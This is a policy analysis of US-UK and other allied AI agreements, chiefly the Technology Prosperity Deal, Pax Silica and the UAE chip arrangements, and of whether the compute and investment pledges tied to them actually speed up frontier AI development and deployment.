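# Do allied AI partnerships such as the US-UK technology deal speed up or slow frontier AI?

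## What have allied governments agreed about AI?

An allied AI partnership is a formal arrangement on artificial intelligence between governments that regard each other as allies or trusted partners. Since 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and a growing number of other states have signed such arrangements on subjects including data centres, chips, weapons and the testing of new models. The main US-UK arrangement is the Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD) of 18 September 2025, which covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. It is a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of what governments intend to do that is usually not legally binding.

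Observers disagree about how these agreements affect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some think the agreements speed it up and concentrate it in American firms, some think they improve oversight, and others think they change very little. Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish development, the research and training that produce a model, from deployment, its release and use. Both use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs) in data centres, but an agreement can affect one without affecting the other.

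Two government bodies appear repeatedly in the agreements. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and it tests frontier models for their capabilities and potential for misuse, as The Business Times reported in *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with developers that let its staff examine models before public release, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Neither body can order a company to do anything, a weakness Transformer stressed in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has much more funding than CAISI, though estimates of the gap differ. The Associated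 Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. By November 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the TPD uses the older name.

### Five kinds of agreement

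Research and investment agreements pair joint science programmes with announcements of company spending. The TPD is mainly an agreement of this kind. In the week of the signing, the UK government announced in *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* that technology companies, most of them American, would put more than £31 billion into British AI and technology, and that the chip designer NVIDIA would work with partners to deploy 120,000 GPUs in the country. The companies made these pledges alongside the memorandum, which doesn't mention the money or hardware.

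Agreements on chips and supply chains, such as Pax Silica, cover the physical inputs to AI. Pax Silica is a US-led declaration of December 2025 that covers everything from minerals to data centres. It had seven original signatories and 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the declaration's purpose as building a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on the supply chains behind AI.

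Defence agreements put AI into military use. In September 2026, 10 Downing Street announced the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership between a British Ministry of Defence taskforce and the US Department of War's chief digital and AI office (*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*). The partnership's stated aim is to speed up delivery of systems that the two armed forces can operate together.

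Testing agreements connect the bodies that examine AI models. The UK and US signed theirs on 1 April 2024, before their institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists a shared approach to evaluations, joint technical research, information-sharing, possible staff exchanges and at least one joint test. The joint test, the only exercise the two sides promised, was to be on "a publicly accessible model", so it did not require access to unreleased models. Britain and Canada announced a similar partnership in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026, with regular exchanges on evaluation methods and an intention to explore coordinated testing, according to a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer carried in *Great Britain*.

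Finally, some trade terms are relevant to AI. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) sets out the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, which is mostly about tariffs on cars, steel, beef and ethanol. It does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but it includes plans to negotiate digital trade provisions and to cooperate on export controls and investment screening. It also has one sentence about continuing talks on a "transformative technology partnership", which became the TPD.

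These kinds overlap. The TPD, for example, has a research programme, a testing clause and a trade condition.

### The AI chapter of the Technology Prosperity Deal

The chapter in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government has an opening paragraph and eight clauses. In the opening paragraph, the governments say they intend to collaborate on building "powerful AI infrastructure", to help researchers get compute, to support new scientific data sets, and to use their expertise in measurement and evaluation to "enable adoption and advance our collective security".

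Three clauses concern science. The longest sets out plans for joint flagship research programmes between agencies such as the US Department of Energy, the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, with biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion as priorities. It also includes a modest plan to share compute, which the agencies would allocate from the two countries' existing public research facilities through existing peer-review processes. Another clause covers automated laboratories and further compute collaboration. The third covers an AI partnership between NASA and the UK Space Agency, including models for lunar and Martian missions.

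Much of the US-UK deal had precedents in earlier cooperation. In *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, Lentini and Adam (2025) reviewed each commitment for BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business group. They note that a 2023 memorandum between the American and British research funders already allowed joint proposals, and that the two space agencies had a history of joint missions. The models mentioned in the deal are scientific ones, for medicine, fusion and space, and nothing in it provides for the two governments to train a general-purpose system together. The text therefore does not support the paper's description of the deal as a commitment to co-develop frontier models.

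In a short clause on exports, the governments say they intend to promote American and British exports of the "full stack" of AI, meaning chips, data centres and models sold as a package. The wording treats both countries alike, but in the White House's announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, the science adviser Michael Kratsios mentioned only American exports, with Britain as a customer. He said the United States "is exporting its world-class tech stack". In a neighbouring clause on secure infrastructure and AI hardware, the governments speak only of "exploring opportunities".

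The governments intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to support the adoption of American and British AI. They do not define "pro-innovation" or name a law that either side would change. Lentini and Adam thought the clause important because they believed the US government had recently moved from safety towards innovation while the British government had become more cautious. If they are right, the clause would require more change from Britain than from the United States. A separate clause on workforce skills comes with no programme or budget.

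The final clause deals most directly with frontier models. CAISI and AISI are to work towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and exchange staff. The 2024 memorandum treated staff exchanges as something to explore and promised a joint test. The new deal states an intention to exchange staff but no longer promises a test. The stated mission has also shifted from AI safety to "secure AI innovation", and according to the White House announcement, the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The governments state that the TPD is not meant to alter existing agreements, so the 2024 programme presumably continues. No clause gives either institute the power to delay a model release.

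### What the signatures are worth

In Part III, the governments declare that the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and does not commit them to spend money. Either side may leave by written notice. If the two cannot agree on an end date, the arrangement ends 180 days after the notice is delivered.

The US-UK technology memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, which is itself not legally binding. Joint work on AI for cancer research therefore depends, at least formally, on talks about tariffs and food standards. Washington used this link in December 2025, when it suspended the technology deal and Kratsios asked for "substantial progress" on trade before work resumed, as TRT World reported in *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Ten months later the deal had been only partly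 revived, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

The same condition applies to the deal's only follow-up arrangements. Ministers are to convene a working group within six months, and officials are to review progress within twelve months and every year after that. Lentini and Adam expected the working group by mid-March 2026, six months after signature. But the memorandum's deadlines run from the date it becomes operative, so a stalled trade negotiation delays the review as well as the work.

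Allied AI agreements normally have little legal force. For instance, 10 Downing Street's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which sets out the British-Ukrainian partnership on military AI, ends with a statement that it creates no legally binding obligations. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that politicians like memoranda because they allow large announcements without the difficult work of procurement and delivery. Lentini and Adam are less critical but partly agree, because they found no clear timelines or measurable targets for the individual commitments. They also report that the two governments had shared some implementation guides with each other but had not published them.

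The TPD could still have an effect even though it is non-binding. A non-binding text can give officials a mandate, put a subject on a minister's calendar, or reassure a company that is choosing where to build. But nobody can tell from the text alone what effect it has, because no one has to do what it describes.

### Six routes to a faster or slower frontier

An agreement could change the pace of AI through compute supply, talent movement, customer adoption, regulation, model testing, or rivalry with other states. Agreements on regulation include many more countries than the US and UK. In June 2026 the US State Department published a list of nearly three dozen countries that had signed an AI declaration under Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The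 declaration is apparently the same text as the AI Opportunity Statement, for which ITIF counts 35 signatories.

| Route | How an agreement could act | Direction claimed | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More chips and data centres in partner countries | Faster development and deployment | UK government |
| Talent | Joint research programmes; staff exchange between institutes | Faster research; better understanding of advanced models | UK government, White House |
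| Adoption | Exports of the "full stack"; joint military projects | Faster deployment | White House, 10 Downing Street |
| Regulation | Shared "pro-innovation" policy; trade pressure on digital rules | Lighter rules, which supporters want and critics fear | MLex on the signatories' commitment; Kirkwood on the risk to British rules |
| Testing | Common methods and evaluations before release | More secure innovation and easier adoption, or little influence on outcomes | White House for the benefits; Transformer for CAISI's lack of influence |
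| Rivalry | An allied bloc that competes with China | A stronger position against China; no direct claim about pace | Atlantic Council |

Most of the claims of acceleration come from the governments that signed the agreements, and they present it as a benefit. Their claims are good evidence of what they intend but poor evidence of the agreements' effects. No government in the table claims that its agreement will slow anything down. Testing is the most obvious way an agreement could do so, since evaluation before release takes time, but the TPD presents evaluation as a way to get AI into use. The argument that everyone will build faster if allies compete harder with China depends on how competitors respond to each other, and it needs its own evidence.

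### How to tell whether an agreement changed anything

For compute, the size of an agreement's effect comes down to a short calculation:

effect on the frontier = amount promised × share delivered × share that is additional ÷ world total

An investment or activity is "additional" if it would not have happened without the agreement. The pledge of 120,000 GPUs is very large for Britain but may be small for the frontier. If, to use three invented figures, half of the GPUs arrive, a fifth of those are additional, and the world has 12 million comparable chips, then the additional chips number 12,000, or 0.1 per cent of the world total. If every promised chip arrived and was additional, the share would be 1 per cent.

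The additional share is the hardest term to estimate, and it depends on whether one is counting a single country's compute or the world's. If an agreement leads a company to build a data centre in Northumberland instead of Texas, it adds to Britain's compute but not to the world's total. This kind of displacement is likely when chips are scarce, since a GPU that goes to one buyer is unavailable to others. An agreement advances the frontier by this route only if it creates compute that would otherwise have existed later or not at all, and if that compute reaches someone who trains frontier models. Chips that universities share for cancer research add to world compute but do not bring the next general-purpose model closer.

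An announcement is only the first input in calculating a deal's effect. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, wrote in *A Special Relationship Reboot?* (2025) that the success of the TPD hinges on converting the announced investments into tangible advances. Announcements also tend to include whatever projects are ready. The UK government's list for September 2025 included a Google data centre in Hertfordshire that opened the week the deal was signed, so the signing cannot have caused its construction. But a comparison that starts on signing day could also understate the deal's effect, because the two governments had been discussing a technology partnership since at least May 2025 and some companies may have brought plans forward in expectation of a deal.

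The same calculation applies only loosely to the other routes. For talent, one can count the researchers who would not otherwise have moved. For testing, one can count the days of delay, which count as a slowdown. For regulation, it may only be possible to compare the rules a country adopted with those it would otherwise have adopted, and that comparison is harder to defend.

A partnership can also affect AI development and deployment in opposite ways. An export programme that fills partner countries with data centres may speed up deployment there, but it slows development for a while if those data centres serve customers with chips that a developer would have used for training. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release, can delay deployment while the developer continues its research, perhaps with help from the unreleased model. Over a few years,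 development and deployment tend to move in the same direction again, because revenue from customers pays for later training and better models attract more customers.

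## Did the US-UK deal add computing power that would not have been built anyway?

By late 2026 the deal had probably added very little compute, and almost none that a developer would use to train frontier models. Most of the data centres that were open or nearly finished by then were already under way when the governments signed the deal. The projects most attributable to the deal had stalled.

If companies deliver half of the computing power they promised, and half of the promises were new, the deal could add a quarter of the promised total. But it would add nothing if everything delivered came from older projects. The British record so far looks closer to zero than to a quarter.

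### What the companies promised

The £31 billion figure comes from a list that the UK government published on 16 September 2025, two days before the signing. The amounts listed add up to about £31.4 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The total excludes Oracle and Amazon because ministers presented their British spending as renewed or earlier commitments. The list gives no amount for NVIDIA or OpenAI, so the total apparently includes no money for Stargate UK, the best-known project of that week. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary from a defence think tank, includes £11 billion from NVIDIA. Adding that would take the total past £42 billion, though some of the £11 billion may be for chips that other firms on the list were going to pay for.

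| Company | Promise in September 2025 | Connection to earlier plans | Position by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion over 2025–2028, including a supercomputer at Loughton, Essex | Spending period began before the deal | Two other data centres near completion in June; left Loughton in October |
| Google | £5 billion over two years | Hertfordshire data centre already built | Data centre open |
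| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion, including a Scottish data centre | Followed £1 billion over the previous year | Doubts about the Scottish power supply |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion to 2030 | Extended a 2023 programme | Period still running |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion, starting in Northamptonshire | Unclear | Unclear |
| BlackRock | £500 million for data centres | Includes the expansion of a site west of London | Unclear |
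| Scale AI | £39 million over two years | Expands its London headquarters | Unclear |
| NVIDIA | 120,000 GPUs, with partners | Unclear | About 54,000 without their announced user |
| OpenAI | Possible use of 8,000 GPUs, later 31,000 | Followed a July 2025 memorandum with the UK government | Paused in April |

Much of this money was not for construction. Microsoft announced that its $30 billion (£22 billion) comprised $15 billion of capital spending and $15 billion for continuing operations, including the 6,000 staff it already employed in Britain. Google's £5 billion also covers research and engineering, some of it at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

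Part of the construction money went to projects planned before the deal. Around June 2026, Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, wrote in *Building the foundations of the UK’s intelligence economy* (2026) that Microsoft was close to finishing data centres in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales, and presented them as a consequence of its $30 billion investment. But a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If these two took the usual time, construction began well before the deal in September 2025.

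CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, chose the Scottish firm DataVita as its partner. In July 2026, Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* reported on a Guardian investigation into what appears to be their project. The Guardian alleged that the development had misrepresented its plans to supply a rural site with a nuclear reactor's worth of power.

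### Stargate UK

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building data centres, mostly in the United States. For the British version, Nscale, a British data centre company founded in 2024, would provide the capacity and NVIDIA would supply the chips. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake here means renting capacity that somebody else builds, so OpenAI promised only to consider renting, a much weaker commitment than the headlines suggested. The only site it named was Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside.

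The idea of a British project predated the TPD. OpenAI had signed a memorandum with the UK government in July 2025 to explore the country's infrastructure needs. The state visit may still have determined when the companies announced the project and how large they made it sound. The Korean reporter 고 summarised documents and interviews that the Guardian published in July 2026 in *오픈AI '스타게이트 UK' 실체 논란*. A person familiar with the project told the newspaper that the government had asked Nscale and OpenAI to take part because it wanted a big announcement.

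The evidence for who asked whom is weak because it comes from one anonymous source, but the documents are consistent with that source's account. OpenAI and Nscale had held no formal meeting with the local council, and the site had no grid connection. NVIDIA's only recorded visit was in February 2026, five months after the announcement. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently never went there before announcing the project. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether the visit included a meeting with council officials.

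The government had also said that the wider North East growth zone would attract up to £30 billion, separate from the £31 billion in company pledges. 고 reports that only £10 billion of this was firm, and that it came from the investment company Blackstone for a different data centre. The other £20 billion, which ministers also presented as investment, was the government's estimate of the cost of filling the site with 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of facilities.

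On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs made long-term investment possible. It had not taken up the lease on the 8,000 chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found that nobody had applied for planning permission or started building at Cobalt Park.

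Energy is a believable reason for pausing Stargate UK. The Next Web reports that industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in America, and AI data centres use a lot of it. The complaint about regulation is harder to accept. It was mainly about copyright, because the government had just dropped a plan to let developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Stargate UK was meant to run finished models, so British rules on training data should have mattered less to it. The Next Web suggests that operating a data centre in Britain could still expose OpenAI to British liability. But ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* notes that in February OpenAI had announced London would host its largest research hub outside the United States, and a research hub seems at least as exposed. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat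 peer, told Computer Weekly that the regulatory excuse was "laughable" given the rules in the rest of Europe.

Another possible explanation for the pause is that OpenAI was saving money before selling shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the pause came as OpenAI was reining in its spending plans ahead of a listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, gave Computer Weekly a similar explanation and added that OpenAI might be trying to get clearer support from ministers.

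The timing favours a financial explanation. British electricity was already expensive in September 2025, so its price cannot by itself explain why OpenAI changed its mind about the British project seven months later. By then OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round, in late March, and analysts expected it to list as early as the fourth quarter. Also in March, OpenAI and Oracle reportedly dropped the expansion of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, where British power prices and copyright law did not apply, partly over financing. But OpenAI kept building elsewhere in the United States, so it was not cutting every project. Most likely, a tighter budget forced OpenAI to choose between projects, and expensive power made the British one a low priority.

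### Loughton and the electricity queue

Microsoft's supercomputer was a firmer plan than Stargate UK. Nscale would build and own a data centre at Loughton, north-east of London, with Microsoft as the main tenant. The plan was for 23,040 NVIDIA chips and 50 megawatts (MW) of power, expandable to 90 MW.

Nscale first expected to switch on the Loughton machine by the end of 2026, then moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 while it waited for newer chips and full planning approval. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reported that the local network operator then told Nscale the grid could not supply the site until the early 2030s. Hardman was still promising the machine in June 2026. On 19 October Microsoft confirmed it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

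Microsoft gave no public reason, but Nscale referred in a statement to an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" (quoted in Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale says it remains committed to the site. It has reportedly talked to Bloom Energy, a Californian supplier of gas-powered fuel cells, about generating electricity there without the grid (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*).

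The two retreats put a much larger share of the planned chips in doubt than of the money. The Loughton data centre would have cost roughly £2 billion, and Stargate UK does not seem to be part of the £31 billion, so at most about 6 per cent of the money is in doubt. But Stargate UK at full size and Loughton together would have used about 54,000 GPUs, which is 90 per cent of what Nscale was going to deploy and 45 per cent of the 120,000 that the government announced. Nscale may find other users for some of them, and Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at a separate Nscale site in west London.

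### What happened when Washington froze the deal

The United States suspended the TPD over trade in mid-December 2025, three months after the signing. Talks restarted in February 2026, as Kirkwood notes, reportedly on nuclear power and fusion, while the AI part stayed stalled. Although nobody designed the suspension as a test, it works as a rough natural experiment because it allows a comparison of outcomes with and without a working agreement. If the companies' investments depended on the agreement, they should have slowed down during the suspension.

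Many projects continued while the US-UK AI talks were frozen. Microsoft kept building in Acton and Newport, and Blackstone kept developing its Northumberland campus. OpenAI announced its London research hub during the freeze, and the local council approved the Loughton site in the middle of the year. Stargate UK and Microsoft's part in Loughton did stop, but OpenAI blamed energy and regulation and Nscale blamed the grid, with neither mentioning the freeze.

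Companies therefore did not need a functioning TPD to carry on, but the comparison can't establish much more than that. Suspending the memorandum cut off no funds and withdrew no permits. Companies may also have expected the freeze to be short because, as TRT World reported, the British government immediately said it wanted to resume work as quickly as possible. A firm with a half-finished data centre will usually complete it despite a diplomatic dispute. And if the deal worked mainly through the publicity of September 2025, the US could not undo that effect by suspending the deal in December.

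There is also no control case, a country like Britain with the same power prices but no technology deal. Norway comes closest. OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a similar project there in July 2025, two months before the TPD, which does not cover Norway. That project was still under way when OpenAI paused the British one, according to ITPro. Industrial power costs more than four times as much in Britain as in Norway. A single pair of countries proves little, but here cheap electricity seems to have mattered more than a technology agreement.

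### How big were the promises?

Engineers measure the size of an AI data centre by the electrical power it can draw. A current AI chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts (MW) in September 2026.

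| Project | Chips | Power | Share of 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, first phase | 8,000 | 12–16 MW | 1.3–1.7% |
| Stargate UK, full size | 31,000 | 47–62 MW | 5–7% |
| Loughton, as announced | 23,040 | 50 MW | 5% |
| All promised GPUs | 120,000 | 180–240 MW | 19–25% |

The Loughton plan's 50 MW for 23,040 chips works out to about 2.2 kW per chip, a little above the assumed range. At that rate, the two phases of Stargate UK would need 17 MW and 67 MW, which doesn't materially change the estimates. If every promised GPU had arrived, Britain would have had about a quarter of the capacity of one American site, spread over several places.

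Comparing spending gives a similar answer. Microsoft's pledge averages £5.5 billion a year and Google's £2.5 billion. On the very generous assumption that all the other companies on the government's list spent their full amounts in a single year, the total for that year would be about £12.4 billion, or $17 billion at the exchange rate that Fortune (2025) used. That would be 2.3 per cent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Microsoft's capital spending in Britain, at $3.75 billion a year, would be 0.5 per cent.

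Even these percentages overstate the addition. The $725 billion covers Microsoft's and Alphabet's worldwide investment, so it presumably includes their construction in Britain, and they may have just moved some of that construction from another country.

### What the chips were for

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, preferably in one place. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, can happen in many smaller data centres near them. Scientists at universities and public laboratories need computing power for their own models, which are usually much smaller.

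OpenAI intended Stargate UK to run its models on British hardware for customers who care where their data is processed, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. The project would therefore have helped deployment in Britain but had hardly any direct effect on development. The Loughton site was to carry Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, whose customers can use rented chips for deployment or development, as can CoreWeave's. Google's pledge is the closest to frontier development because it includes research at DeepMind, but DeepMind was based in London long before the deal. The deal's plan for public research is to share existing public machines, which adds no chips.

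Chips that serve users can still help training indirectly. If OpenAI answers British requests on rented British hardware, it can use some of its American chips for other work, such as training. The first phase of Stargate UK would have freed up at most 8,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the largest site's capacity. The pause probably slowed training just as little, because NVIDIA could sell those chips to another buyer.

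### The best case for a real effect

A better argument for the deal than the headline sums is that a government has a strong reason to remove obstacles to a project it has announced next to an American president. Microsoft said that its ability to invest so much rested "in no small measure" on the government's work on planning, electricity and regulation. Britain could have made these domestic reforms without the deal, and a company has reasons to be polite on the eve of a state visit. Still, the deal may have made ministers push harder for the reforms.

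The Loughton data centre is the best evidence that the deal added computing power that would not have been built anyway. IBTimes UK reports that Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, wrote to the chief executive of Epping Forest District Council to urge approval of the project, and that planning officers cited his letter when they approved it. A less famous project would plausibly have waited longer. But the data centre also needs electricity, which planning permission does not provide, and the site has produced no computing power.

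The North East growth zone, which the government announced together with the deal, is meant to provide more practical help. According to Verdict, projects in Britain's growth zones get help with planning, access to the grid and, from 2027, relief on energy costs. Blackstone's European chairman said in September 2025 that the designation should help speed up the company's campus. But as of April 2026, the zones in Oxfordshire and North Wales had not yet found private investment partners.

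Limited grid access is the strongest reason to doubt that the deal added computing power. Requests for grid connections rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, before the deal. In June 2026, 315 data centres were waiting for a combined 73 GW, which TechRadar puts at 62 per cent more than the country's entire capacity. With a queue that long, moving one project forward delays others unless someone also builds more power stations and cables. Giving the TPD's projects priority would therefore mostly change which companies get electricity in Britain.

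Britain may not be short of data centres in general. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, mapped the sector and concluded that much of its capacity is unused. Some of that space may be unsuitable for AI chips, which need far more power per rack than ordinary servers. But if suitable space is also empty, another building adds no computing power until a customer wants to fill it with chips.

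Investor confidence is the hardest effect to test. Peter Kyle, then business secretary, claimed in April 2026 that the technology partnership had unleashed, or was unleashing, $300 billion of commercial activity between the two countries, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle touts US opportunities as OpenAI pauses UK investment*. That is seven times the companies' pledges, and he did not say how much of it would have happened without the partnership. Nscale may be a better example. Patrizio writes that the value of its contracts grew from $100 million to more than $103 billion in two and a half years, and appearing at a state visit probably helped a young company looking for customers. However, about 85 per cent of those contracts are with Microsoft and Anthropic, and Nscale also builds in Norway and the United States, so its success does not necessarily bring more chips to Britain.

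The best reason not to conclude yet that the deal had no effect is that grid connections in Britain take three to eight years. A project that began with the deal might get power between 2028 and 2033. The government told the Guardian that the North East zone would have more than 400 MW from 2028 and eventually 1.1 GW. At Loughton's 2.2 kW a chip, 400 MW would run about 180,000 chips, more than all those promised in 2025. That would be a large change for Britain. But Blackstone was already developing its campus when the government created the zone, so the deal's effect would be limited to the time that the designation saved and any chips that companies would not otherwise have installed.

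## Do agreements with other partners spread computing power and talent or concentrate them?

Agreements with other partners spread computing hardware a little but leave most of the control with the United States. A few partners, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE), now receive advanced American chips that they used to struggle to buy. But American companies will run or rent much of the new capacity, and American export law applies to the chips wherever they are. The agreements have done almost nothing to spread or concentrate talent.

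### What Pax Silica has produced

The Pax Silica Declaration is short and contains no numbers, so the signatories don't promise a specific quantity of chips, megawatts or dollars. In the full text, published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, they encourage joint projects at every stage of the AI supply chain, from refining minerals to "frontier foundation models". They intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment and on keeping sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". They also seek to build only data centres and networks that such countries do not control. The benefit that most partners want appears in one sentence, where the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack".

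Pax Silica grew quickly from its seven founding members, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April, and ten more signed in the week of a Washington summit in June. The 25 signatories that ITIF counted in August appear to be 24 countries and the European Union. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories depend on. The Atlantic Council noted that the country at first attended without signing, but by June The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* listed it among the members.

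At the same summit, governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which also covers wider access to AI and digital infrastructure. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, the supply-chain group. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction.

Pax Silica has gained signatures faster than it has produced projects. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a Washington think tank, supports the initiative but wrote in the summer of 2026 that, apart from the AI statement, there were "few tangible outcomes to date" (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). He lists a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot called Pax Pass to speed AI goods through Panama's ports and customs, and a proposed investment fund with money from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of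 Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE.

The largest physical project is an industrial hub in the Philippines. In April 2026 the US and Philippine governments announced a 4,000-acre site north of Manila, though the local land authority still had to check whether it had that much land in one piece, according to AsiaOne's *Philippines, US to build industrial hub to strengthen supply chain security*. Officials reported interest from five companies and hoped to break ground by 2028, according to Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica seen breaking ground in LEC by 2028* (2026). In mid-November the governments still had not signed the framework agreement, though Philippine officials expected to do so by the end of the year. The hub would be the first Pax Silica site, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), which also describes protests over the possible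 displacement of farming and fishing communities. The plan is to manufacture electronics there, which would add to the supply of parts for data centres some years from now but adds no computing power today.

In November ten of the participants, not including the EU, went further with the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed subjects including AI adoption, supply chains and security. The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses the US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence", though according to a footnote some participants take this to mean just artificial intelligence.

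Pax Silica has therefore had no measurable effect on the amount or location of AI compute. The agreements that have moved chips are bilateral, and the most important are with Gulf states.

### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The US and the UAE made their deal in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for NVIDIA chips and other American technology (Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Washington approved Emirati buyers on the condition that the UAE commit to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

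The main product of the bargain is the UAE-US AI Campus, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), more than five times that of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42.

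Much less than 5 GW was close to running by late 2026. The partners expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts (MW) before the end of the year. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that officials said 500 MW on one visit to Washington, but nearly every other account, including the Emirati ambassador's, gives 200 MW. The ambassador said in May that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). In an opinion piece, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), Andrea Zanon wrote that in late October it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and that everything after it was only planned.

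Even 200 MW is a lot by British standards. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, it would power 100,000 to 133,000 chips, about as many as all the companies together promised Britain in September 2025.

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the authorities were revising the plan for the rest of the campus in response, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

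The UAE's legal access to chips improved in July 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, moved the country into its most favourable group. Some newspapers reported that advanced chips no longer needed licences there. That was wrong, as The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) pointed out, because the exemption covers only recipients that BIS has approved by name. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* gives the list:

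- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, for 270 days.

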